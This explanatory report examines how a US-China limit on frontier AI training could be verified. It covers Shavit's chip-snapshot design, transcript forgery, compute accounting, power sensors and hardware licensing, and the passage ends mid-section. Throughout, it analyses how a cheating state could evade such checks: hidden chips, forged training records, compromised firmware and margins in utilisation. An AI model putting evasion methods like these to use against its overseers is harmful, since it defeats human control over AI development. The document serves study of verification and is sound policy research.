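# Can a US-China agreement on frontier AI be verified?

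## What an agreement would restrict and what would have to be checked

In arms control, verification means checking that the other party keeps to an agreement without relying on its word. Since about 2023, researchers have asked whether the United States and China could verify a limit on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The two governments now hold official talks on AI, but by early December 2026 they had published no joint limit on what companies in either country may build.

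### The talks so far

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called this the only concrete understanding the two countries had reached on AI, and noted that the Geneva channel did not outlast the change of US administration.

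Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026, where they discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). A first round of official talks under Trump followed in September. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected the delegates to look for basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier model (*Washington Examiner*, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The process is still at an early stage, because the parties have yet to define what they would limit, and nobody can verify a limit until they do.

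After a summit in Washington that same month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost word for word, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

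The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control (Xinhua, ed. Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action, which Xinhua's report did not mention. Even if both sides keep this pledge, it covers how armed forces use AI and would leave companies free to train any model they like. The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

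### How good a check has to be

In the same interview Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead, as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Most officials on either side would probably say something similar, which is why a promise without verification would achieve little. Even if both governments would rather slow down together than race, each fears slowing down alone, because a rival that kept training might gain better tools for cyberattack or weapons research, or a permanent lead. A government that cannot see what the other is doing has to plan for cheating, most obviously by continuing to race.

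Verification can only address the fear that the other side will cheat. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and better inspection would not make such terms more attractive.

Arms controllers have never asked for checks that catch every violation. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, gave the Senate the usual American test in 1988, during hearings on the treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles. He said verification is effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit. In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added that the checks should also reveal patterns of small violations, even where no single one is dangerous.

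The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, works to a similar standard. Its 1972 model safeguards agreement sets the aim of timely detection when a state diverts "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The agency has since defined a significant quantity of plutonium as eight kilograms, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, and set a goal of detecting a loss of unirradiated plutonium within about a month.

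Applied to AI, the test requires the parties to agree on how much computing makes a violation significant. They must also be able to detect a violation and respond before the violator benefits from it. A large training run lasts weeks or months, so inspectors who visited once a year could miss one entirely.

### Why the proposals monitor chips

Developers build a large AI model by training it: they run an enormous number of arithmetic operations that adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total count of these operations, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations, each one addition or multiplication). For the language models in common use, a rule of thumb puts it at

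training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens of training text),

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion weights that reads 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly 2 × 10^25.

Developers train frontier models on AI chips rather than ordinary computers. An AI chip is a data-centre processor specialised for training and running large models. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, whatever type of chip supplies it, so inspectors can use it to add up mixed stocks of American and Chinese hardware.

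Inspectors would have no practical way to track code, because anyone can copy a training program in seconds, keep it on a laptop and send it across a border without leaving a trace that a satellite or a customs officer could find. Chips would be easier to track because they are physical objects. Each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a large installation draws as much electricity as a town and needs cooling equipment on roofs or next to buildings.

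AI chips also come from very few places, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could in principle monitor the production of most of the world's supply.

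China is working to end this concentration. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could buy under licence because they were trying to build their own supply, though he thought them "probably many years behind". Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and general-purpose processors out of their analysis, and do not settle whether a determined cheat could train a forbidden model on them.

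### Three kinds of deal

What inspectors must check depends on what the parties have promised. The simplest promise to check is to switch off the chips. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and whether they draw power, which they could largely establish with meters and seals. A halt to training alone is harder to check, because companies would keep running finished models for customers on the same machines, and inspectors would have to tell the two activities apart.

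A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which an activity is banned or needs monitoring. The parties can define it as a total (FLOP) or as a rate (FLOP per second). A limit on the rate restricts the size of a facility, which inspectors can check by counting chips. A limit on the total applies to a training run, so inspectors would have to know how long the run lasted, whether the developer had split it between several sites, and whether what looked like two models was one model trained in two stages. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 design addresses limits on the total.

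The third possibility is a requirement to test each model for dangerous abilities before release. Counting chips would be of little use for checking compliance. Inspectors would need access to the model, some assurance that the company deploys the same version it submitted for testing, and a way of knowing that it is not using a stronger, untested model internally.

Most of the detailed proposals would limit the compute used in training, but their limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) set it at 10^27. The lowest limit is about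 a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and the highest is about fifty times what GPT-4 used.

The table converts the limits into hardware, assuming H100s that work at 40% of their peak speed.

| Limit on a training run | Proposed by | H100s that reach it in a year | H100s that reach it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | about 80 | about 1,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | about 800 | about 10,000 |
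| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | about 80,000 | about 1 million |

A low limit on computing forbids more of what its supporters fear but is much harder to police. Eighty chips fit in ten servers, which would go unnoticed in the basement of an office building, while eighty thousand need a power supply that is hard to hide. A limit that was strict enough when the parties signed may also have to fall later, because developers need less computing to reach a given ability as training methods improve.

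### Known chips, new chips, hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that computing power must be under control wherever there is enough of it to break the agreement. They derive three tasks from this principle.

Inspectors have to check that declared chips aren't used for forbidden work, track new chips from the factory to a monitored building, and find hidden chips, whose existence or location the owner has kept from them. If inspectors track every new chip from the start, only chips that existed before the agreement can be hidden, and the search is limited to the first months instead of continuing indefinitely, as it would if they missed new chips.

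The first two tasks have a crude fallback. If inspectors cannot tell what a known data centre is doing, the parties can cut its power, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliable because the chips sit together in one place. If production becomes too hard to follow, the parties can stop it at a handful of factories. There is no comparable fallback for chips nobody knows about, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds fall. They also found that the eight proposals they compared pay most attention to known chips, where verification is strongest. They assess only technical feasibility, not whether Beijing or Washington would let foreign inspectors near its data centres or agree to switch them off.

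### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear inspection has the same three tasks. Under IAEA safeguards a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh, seal and film it, and track new material as it arrives. For decades the agency concentrated on what states had declared. Then, after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme, part of it at Tuwaitha, a site they routinely visited to check declared material. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples to look for undeclared work. Iraq's example supports those who worry most about hidden chips.

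The START treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer political parallel because two armed rivals inspected each other. Under New START, which ran from 2011 to February 2026, the parties exchanged data on their missiles and bombers, gave each one a unique identifier, and could make up to eighteen on-site inspections a year. They also promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, the satellites and other sensors a state uses to monitor the other side without its help. A register of AI chips with serial numbers and spot checks would be much like these arrangements.

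Nuclear inspectors can test a sample of uranium to tell whether it is power-station fuel, which usually contains 3 to 5% of the fissile isotope uranium-235, or bomb material, which contains around 90%. AI inspectors can't do the same with chips, because a chip that has spent a month on a forbidden training run is physically the same as one that has spent it answering customers' questions. They would have to learn something about the computation itself, which is what companies and governments most want to keep secret.

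The other difference is that software can be copied. Parties to an arms treaty can largely undo a violation by cutting up a missile or diluting enriched uranium. A trained model is a file that fits on a few disks, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. If inspectors discover a forbidden model after someone has copied it, wiping the data centre achieves little. For AI, therefore, Nitze's "in time" means before the training run has finished.

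Optimists think the parties could soon check a halt, mostly with existing methods, and after some years of research could also check that AI chips are used only as permitted. Sceptics answer that neither kind of check would be good enough, or ready early enough, to bind two rivals who each suspect the other of cheating.

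## Shavit's proposal for detecting a forbidden training run

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed the first detailed design for checking compliance with a limit on training compute. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The title refers to how closely inspectors would have to watch the world's AI chips to notice someone training a model of that size.

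Shavit assumes that the party under inspection is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that would gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Such a party may be a government with skilled hackers, full possession of the chips and plenty of money to spend on deception. It will not expel the inspectors, because refusing to cooperate would look like guilt. That seems a fair description of the US or China as long as each wants the deal to survive, but the design offers no protection against a government that has decided to leave.

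### Snapshots, transcripts and a directory of chips

A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them into shards and put one shard on each chip. Every training step updates every shard, so each chip's memory always holds a current piece of the model. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, interrupt training at random moments and copy the shard to the owner's storage as a "weight snapshot". The firmware also computes a hash of the snapshot, a short string that anyone with the same data can recompute and that is practically impossible to produce from different data. It keeps the hash on the chip or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The weights stay with the owner, and inspectors can't learn anything about the model from the hash alone.

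Each chip has to take its snapshots at random moments, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. Snapshots should also be rare, since the chips in a training run work in step and the others may have to wait while one pauses to take one. Shavit's examples use one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. The chip would run only firmware signed by its manufacturer, so the owner could not install a version without the logging function.

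A snapshot is a very long list of numbers with no label. To interpret it, inspectors need the training transcript, which the owner must keep for every run. The transcript contains the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals (checkpoints). For each snapshot on an inspected chip, the owner must produce the transcript of the run it came from. Otherwise, an owner could hand over an accurate record of a permitted run and never mention the forbidden one. The requirement covers small runs too, because an inspector with a single shard of a model can't tell how large the rest of the model was.

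Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors would instead choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. They would start from the earlier one, repeat the steps in between with the recorded data, and check whether the result is close to the later one. They would do this in a trusted cluster, a small set of chips with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The owner loads the secret data, the cluster confirms that the data's hashes match those the owner reported earlier, and the only output is "passed" or "failed". Once a transcript has passed, inspectors can run other programs on it there, for example to add up the training compute, search the data for forbidden material, or test the finished model for dangerous abilities.

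All of this would be useless against hidden chips, so Shavit wants governments to track each new chip from the factory to its buyer and record it in a directory of owners. Inspectors draw serial numbers from the directory at random and ask to see those chips, either on site or at a neutral place where the owner sends the servers. They confirm the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. These inspections are necessary because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its security features. Shavit hopes that most such attacks leave damage that an inspector would find later.

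### How many chips inspectors would have to examine

Inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip from each forbidden run. Shavit's formula for the number they must examine is easiest to read in two steps:

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q) × T_m / T

The symbols mean:

- s: chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- T_m: length of a monitoring period, in days
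- p: the probability of detection that the inspectors want
- H: the compute threshold, in FLOP
- a: operations that one chip performs in a day
- T: length of the training run, in days
- C: number of chips the owner has
- f: average number of snapshots per chip per day
- q: the chance that one randomly chosen chip gives the run away

A run of H operations in T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so H/(aTC) is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The bracketed term is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. If inspectors draw n chips, the chance that every draw misses is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for n gives the ratio of logarithms, and the factor T_m/T spreads the draws over the monitoring periods.

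A training run the size of Chinchilla's needs about 6,670 chip-days on H100s, or 18 chips for a year, if each chip performs its peak of 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day. If the owner has 1,000 H100s, with T = 365, T_m = 30 and f = 0.1, q is about 0.0174. A 90% chance of detection then takes about 132 inspections a year, or eleven a month, which is the figure in Shavit's table. The table's caption gives T as 30 days, but the calculation gives that figure only if 30 days is the monitoring period and the run lasts a year. If the owner has 100,000 chips, the same chance of detecting the run takes about 13,300 inspections a year.

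The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, H. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there, so inspectors have to catch one from the next H operations. They can also cover runs between the limit and twice the limit by setting H to half the real limit in the formula, which doubles the number of inspections. To catch a run before it reaches the limit, they can set H to a smaller fraction of the limit and inspect continuously.

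Cheaters gain little by changing how many chips they use or how long the run lasts. If they use fewer chips for longer, each sample inspectors take is less likely to include one of them, but inspectors can take more samples. Shavit calculates that the probability of detection falls by less than 5% even if the run lasts 100 times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely. Cheating works better if several companies each lend a few chips, which a government could order them to do. To counter this, Shavit proposes treating all the chips in the world as if they had one owner.

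That makes C very large. When q is small and p, f and T_m are unchanged, the formula reduces to about 2.4 times the number of forbidden runs that the whole stock could complete in a year. The table below applies Shavit's formula to an assumed round figure of 20 million H100-equivalents, using Shavit's guess that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. The results do not appear in the 2023 paper.

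| Compute threshold | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | about 15,000 | about 15 |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 150,000 | about 150 |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 1.5 million | about 1,500 |

Shavit himself estimated that a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP would require 232 inspectors, assuming a stock of chips half as large again, and compared this with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Staffing is therefore no obstacle at the higher limits, but the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues want would require several times as many inspectors as the IAEA has. For a fixed threshold, the number of inspectors needed also grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips. These estimates assume that every chip is in the directory and keeps an accurate log, and that inspectors can recognise a false transcript, which nobody knew how to do.

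### Why a false transcript is hard to recognise

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues had already addressed a similar problem with proof of learning, a way for developers to show that they had trained a model themselves and had not stolen it. The developer keeps checkpoints and data, and a verifier repeats some segments of the training and accepts them if the results are close enough to the recorded checkpoints. The verifier has to allow some difference because repeating the same steps on ordinary hardware gives slightly different results. Forgers can exploit this allowance, since they don't have to reproduce the real training run, only a chain of checkpoints in which each link passes the test. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) recount in *SciCheck* that other researchers soon built such chains with less work than honest training takes.

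Arms inspectors would need what Shavit calls proof of training transcript, which he considers strictly harder than proof of learning. A thief who claims to have trained a stolen model has only the finished weights and perhaps the data. A cheating state has the true transcript, because it did the training, and can alter only the parts that would incriminate it. Cost is also a weaker deterrent. Proof of learning works if forgery costs more than honest training, but a government might willingly pay double to hide a forbidden run.

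Shavit formally defines this with two numbers. A protocol is J-efficient if the check takes at most time J, and F-hard if no forgery method taking less than time F can produce a substantially different transcript that the check reliably accepts. Inspectors want a small J and an enormous F. Shavit had no protocol with provable values for either, and left finding one as an open problem. Inspectors also see only one shard of the model, so a forger could try to match that shard and invent the rest. Shavit suspects that this is about as hard as forging the whole model, but offers only an intuition for it.

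Some precautions make forgery harder. An owner might report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced. Inspectors can rule this out by requiring every run to begin from random weights that a public program generates from a short seed. They can also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

The most useful precaution is for the chip's firmware to log a hash of the settings and of the data in their planned order before training starts. At that point the owner does not know when a snapshot will occur or what the weights will be by then, and so cannot prepare a false data list that leads to the right snapshot. If the owner changes the list after the snapshot, it will no longer match the hash.

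Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitment to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Much of the training data comes from these attempts, so it does not exist when the run begins. A partial remedy might be to commit to the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds, then recompute a sample of the attempts afterwards. This would require a way to check the model's outputs as well as its training.

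### Limits that Shavit acknowledges

Even with a perfect transcript test, the design would not cover every chip. By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to upgrade or even find them. Shavit expected these chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them, but their number grows each year that factories ship chips without the logging function. A training run small enough to use only these chips and consumer hardware can escape notice.

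AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Shavit concludes that some chips would need an exemption. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that owners agree to have monitored, which is a serious concession in a deal between rivals. The design does not cover small training runs, including those that adapt an existing large model to a harmful purpose, or copies of already-trained models.

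Finally, Shavit mentions that a chipmaker could help someone cheat by writing firmware with a secret way to switch off the logging, and suggests using open-source security components that any government can examine. This is a realistic concern between the United States and China, since each would rely on logs from chips designed by the other side's companies.

### What researchers have built since

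Repeatability has improved most. Repeated training runs drift apart because computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits, and a chip normally adds numbers in whatever order they become available. Unless the order is fixed, a mismatch between two hashes is no evidence of tampering, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026). Software that fixes the order removes the drift. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, reported that exact repetition adds an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Gensyn reports identical results even across different types of hardware in *Verde Verification System In Production*. If repetition is exact, inspectors no longer need the tolerance that helped forgers. Larger models are still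 a problem because, when developers split single layers between chips, the existing settings for exact repetition reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89%, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

Random re-running now works on small and medium-sized models. Nguyen and colleagues divided each run into segments, had the trainer commit to its checkpoints after every pass through the data, and only then randomly chose which segments to repeat. If a fraction x of the segments are fabricated, k random draws catch at least one with probability at least 1 − (1 − x)^k, so 22 draws give a 90% chance when a tenth are fabricated. Their experiments roughly matched the formula. They also tried to detect forgeries from statistics alone, without repeating any segments, but no method they tested could distinguish an honest run from a fabricated one that replayed genuine statistics. Their models were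 tiny, with at most 500,000 weights.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) went up to 2 billion. Its system writes a signed record of every training step, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after, and repeats about 1% of the steps. It slowed training by at most 19% and detected almost every attempt to add, remove or replace enough data to corrupt the model. Liu and Sharma also found that an earlier method, co-developed by Shavit, often missed undeclared additions of data. That method looks for signs that a model has recently memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on.

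Their system would not yet be good enough for a treaty. Its security in practice depends on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge, copy or alter this program. That assumption may hold for academics competing on a leaderboard, the use they have in mind, but it is less likely to hold against an intelligence service that keeps the machine in its own building. A valid record of one run also doesn't rule out another by the same owner, and Shavit's snapshots were meant to detect such additional runs.

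Cryptography might one day replace the trusted cluster. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can show that a computation took place as described without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove single training steps and combine the proofs into one certificate for a whole run. These systems are still very slow. One that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite needs about 250 seconds to prove a single step of light fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights, and a frontier run has millions of full steps. The researchers propose proving only random samples of the work, and estimate that a usable prototype is about three years away, with 13 research problems to solve first. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning. It also excludes mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Leading Chinese models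 such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are of this type.

Inference, the running of a finished model, is easier to check than training. Each answer depends only on a fixed model and a small input, so a verifier can recompute a sample of answers. *DiFR* (2025) provides a test for whether differences between the original and recomputed answers are harmless rounding or signs of a different model or settings. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time for a proof from minutes to milliseconds, but explicitly excludes training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* is the most relevant work for an agreement that halts training while companies continue to serve customers. It argues that ordinary inference splits naturally into independent pieces and that frontier training cannot be split this way. A data centre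 that proved its work was split into such pieces would show that it was not training a frontier model, without revealing what the work was.

The physical parts of Shavit's design are less developed than the software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates snapshot logging on chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) still list secure chip features, trusted clusters and tests for forged training records as unsolved problems, and expect a determined state to evade the technical checks until research has made substantial progress. There is a modest precedent for the cluster. Lawfare reports a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect the code that would handle secret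 data. But they were willing partners, and a US-China cluster would have to satisfy two governments that suspect each other of sabotage.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* keeps Shavit's advance commitments, random samples and re-running, but gathers the evidence by recording traffic between machines, so verification would not have to wait for chips that log their own activity.

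## The case that compliance could be checked well enough

The optimists claim that the parties could soon verify a halt and could later check chips that keep running. These two claims rest on different arguments, and critics often answer one with objections to the other.

### Switching the chips off

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, and they accept sacrifices that most governments would not. Their draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices) outside a monitored site. Police and intelligence agencies would find existing chips through supply records, compulsory reports, electricity use,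 informants and inspections at short notice. Inspectors would then have continuous physical access to the chips, and owners would have to switch off any chip whose use inspectors could not verify.

Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take nearly five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the point at which the draft treaty bans a training run, so the exemption looks safe enough for the ban. They would reach 10^22 FLOP, above which a run needs approval, in about 18 days. An owner could therefore violate the approval requirement with hardware that the treaty lets anyone keep.

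Meters and seals are enough to check that chips are off, because 100,000 running H100s draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Inspectors would learn only how many chips there are and where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, concludes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most of the other methods it reviews need years of research. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that access can replace technology, so a government that lets foreign inspectors walk through its data centres needs fewer sophisticated monitoring devices than one that keeps them out.

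The drawback is losing everything else the chips do. Scher and colleagues want companies to keep serving customers with existing models, so from the first day inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training. If the inspectors' tools turn out to be poor, the draft calls for switching off more chips. That protects against undetected training, but a government losing billions in idle hardware has a reason to leave the agreement.

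### Six layers of checks

Much of the case for checking chips that keep running comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute. In 2024 Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Lennart Heim of GovAI and colleagues made the general case for regulating AI through computing power. Later that year Heim and Leonie Koessler, also of GovAI, added that training compute is only a crude guide to danger and proposed using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing. Inspectors could then ignore most small training runs, but they would have to be sure that chip owners declare the large ones.

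Heim later moved to the research organisation RAND and co-wrote the fullest design so far, the 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues. The paper draws on a literature review and 18 interviews with specialists in fields such as chips, computer security and international relations. It describes six layers of checks, any one of which could in principle be enough to verify an agreement.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
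|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip signs a record of the programs and data it runs | Inspectors must trust the chip's maker, and flawed chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices log a sample of the data that passes between chips or servers | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, heat or electromagnetic signals | They measure computation only indirectly |
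| Whistleblower programmes | Staff meet inspectors regularly and can report violations in confidence | A cheat may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Its results are uncertain and hard to share |

The argument for using six layers is that a country that cheated would have to defeat all of them. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. The layers would not be fully independent, because one government controls the building, the electricity and the staff. Baker and colleagues reply that tampering with the technical layers would require people who might leak it. Frontier models involve many people, with 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper and 1,254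 in Google DeepMind's Gemini paper.

The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but they may weaken over time because a secret project needs fewer engineers as AI takes over more of the work. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train the AI systems that do this work to report violations, but they admit that a party that cheats could remove the training.

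The technical layers are less ready, and the authors expect a state could get around them for now. On-chip security features have the worst record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in the technologies it and AMD use to protect data and secure a computer's start-up. Engineers usually can't repair such flaws in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

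### Making the numbers add up

Inspectors could also check compliance without altering the chips, using what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The owner declares every job, and inspectors check that these jobs add up to roughly the amount of computation they estimate from the sensor readings. Any large remainder could be a hidden training run.

Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 H100s and that electricity meters show all of them active for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The owner declares jobs that took 9 × 10^24 operations in total, and inspectors confirm this by re-running samples in a trusted cluster. They then convert operations into time:

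chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. At peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. If inspectors assume 50% utilisation, the declared jobs would have used 5 million chip-hours, with another 2.2 million unaccounted for. The remaining hours would be enough for a hidden run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

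But an honest owner could produce the same figures. If the chips had run at 35% of their peak, the declared jobs would have filled the whole month. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and the quality of the programming. Inspectors have to assume high utilisation so that cheats can't pass off hidden work as inefficiency, but honest owners who run their chips inefficiently then fail the test. Baker and colleagues propose sending engineers to help such owners reach the assumed utilisation. That would amount to technology transfer between the United States and China, although Baker and colleagues think the gains would be limited because training runs commonly reach about 50% already.

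A second method estimates operations from the power the chips draw. This is difficult for training, because chips often repeat calculations to avoid fetching stored results, and the repeats use power without adding to the declared total. Inference doesn't normally involve such repeats.

The third method compares the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a version with a Rogowski coil, a loop that measures the current in a cable without touching the conductor. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while a chip was idle, training or answering queries, and fitted a statistical model to the permitted work alone. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When the chip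 alternated between forbidden training and answering permitted queries, the model caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

Those are strong results for a cheap sensor. But the monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with a monitor on each of 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might be able to ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should trigger thousands of monitors together. The reference recording is a more serious weakness. If the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording "permitted" work, the monitor can miss later training. To prevent this, inspectors would have to run the reference jobs themselves.

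Even good accounting leaves a margin of error, which matters more the more chips a country has. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job in chip-hours, so that outsiders can see how much computing goes into building stronger models. They concede that the basic version could not verify a slowdown, but argue that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. For 100,000 H100s over a year, 6% is about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to hide dozens of runs at the 10^24 limit but far too little for one at the 10^27 limit. A country with 1.5 million H100s could exceed the 10^27 limit within the same margin if it could combine the small amounts of unexplained computing at all its data centres into one run.

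### Limits built into the hardware

Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are built into or attached to a chip and report or limit its use, would leave less to infer. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND examined two that the US government could require as a condition of exporting chips. With offline licensing, a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a new digital licence, so hidden chips would eventually become useless. A fixed set lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small group of other chips, so that nobody can combine many groups into a large training cluster.

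Scher and Thiergart consider a similar limit on bandwidth especially promising. They give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could still carry text, since even 100,000 tokens a second come to less than half a megabyte. But groups of chips training one model together would have to exchange updates to all its weights, about 200 gigabytes each time for a model with 100 billion weights, unless developers found a way to compress them. Inspectors could enforce the limit with slightly modified existing equipment and would not need to see any code. The limit's effect depends on the compute threshold, because 128 H100s working alone would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months but would need more than 600 years to reach 10^27.

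James Petrie and colleagues have proposed a more general device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It puts a separate security processor next to the AI chip and seals both in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. The parties can update the processor's rules. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

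A device that can shut down a chip used to break the rules can also shut it down for other reasons. Neither government would want the other's officials to hold the licences for its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, the owner could issue its own licences on a few designated chips that inspectors monitor. The inspectors would then see what is running but could not veto it.

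### Keeping track of each chip

Most of these checks assume that inspectors know where the chips are. The basic tool is an audited registry like Shavit's directory of chips.

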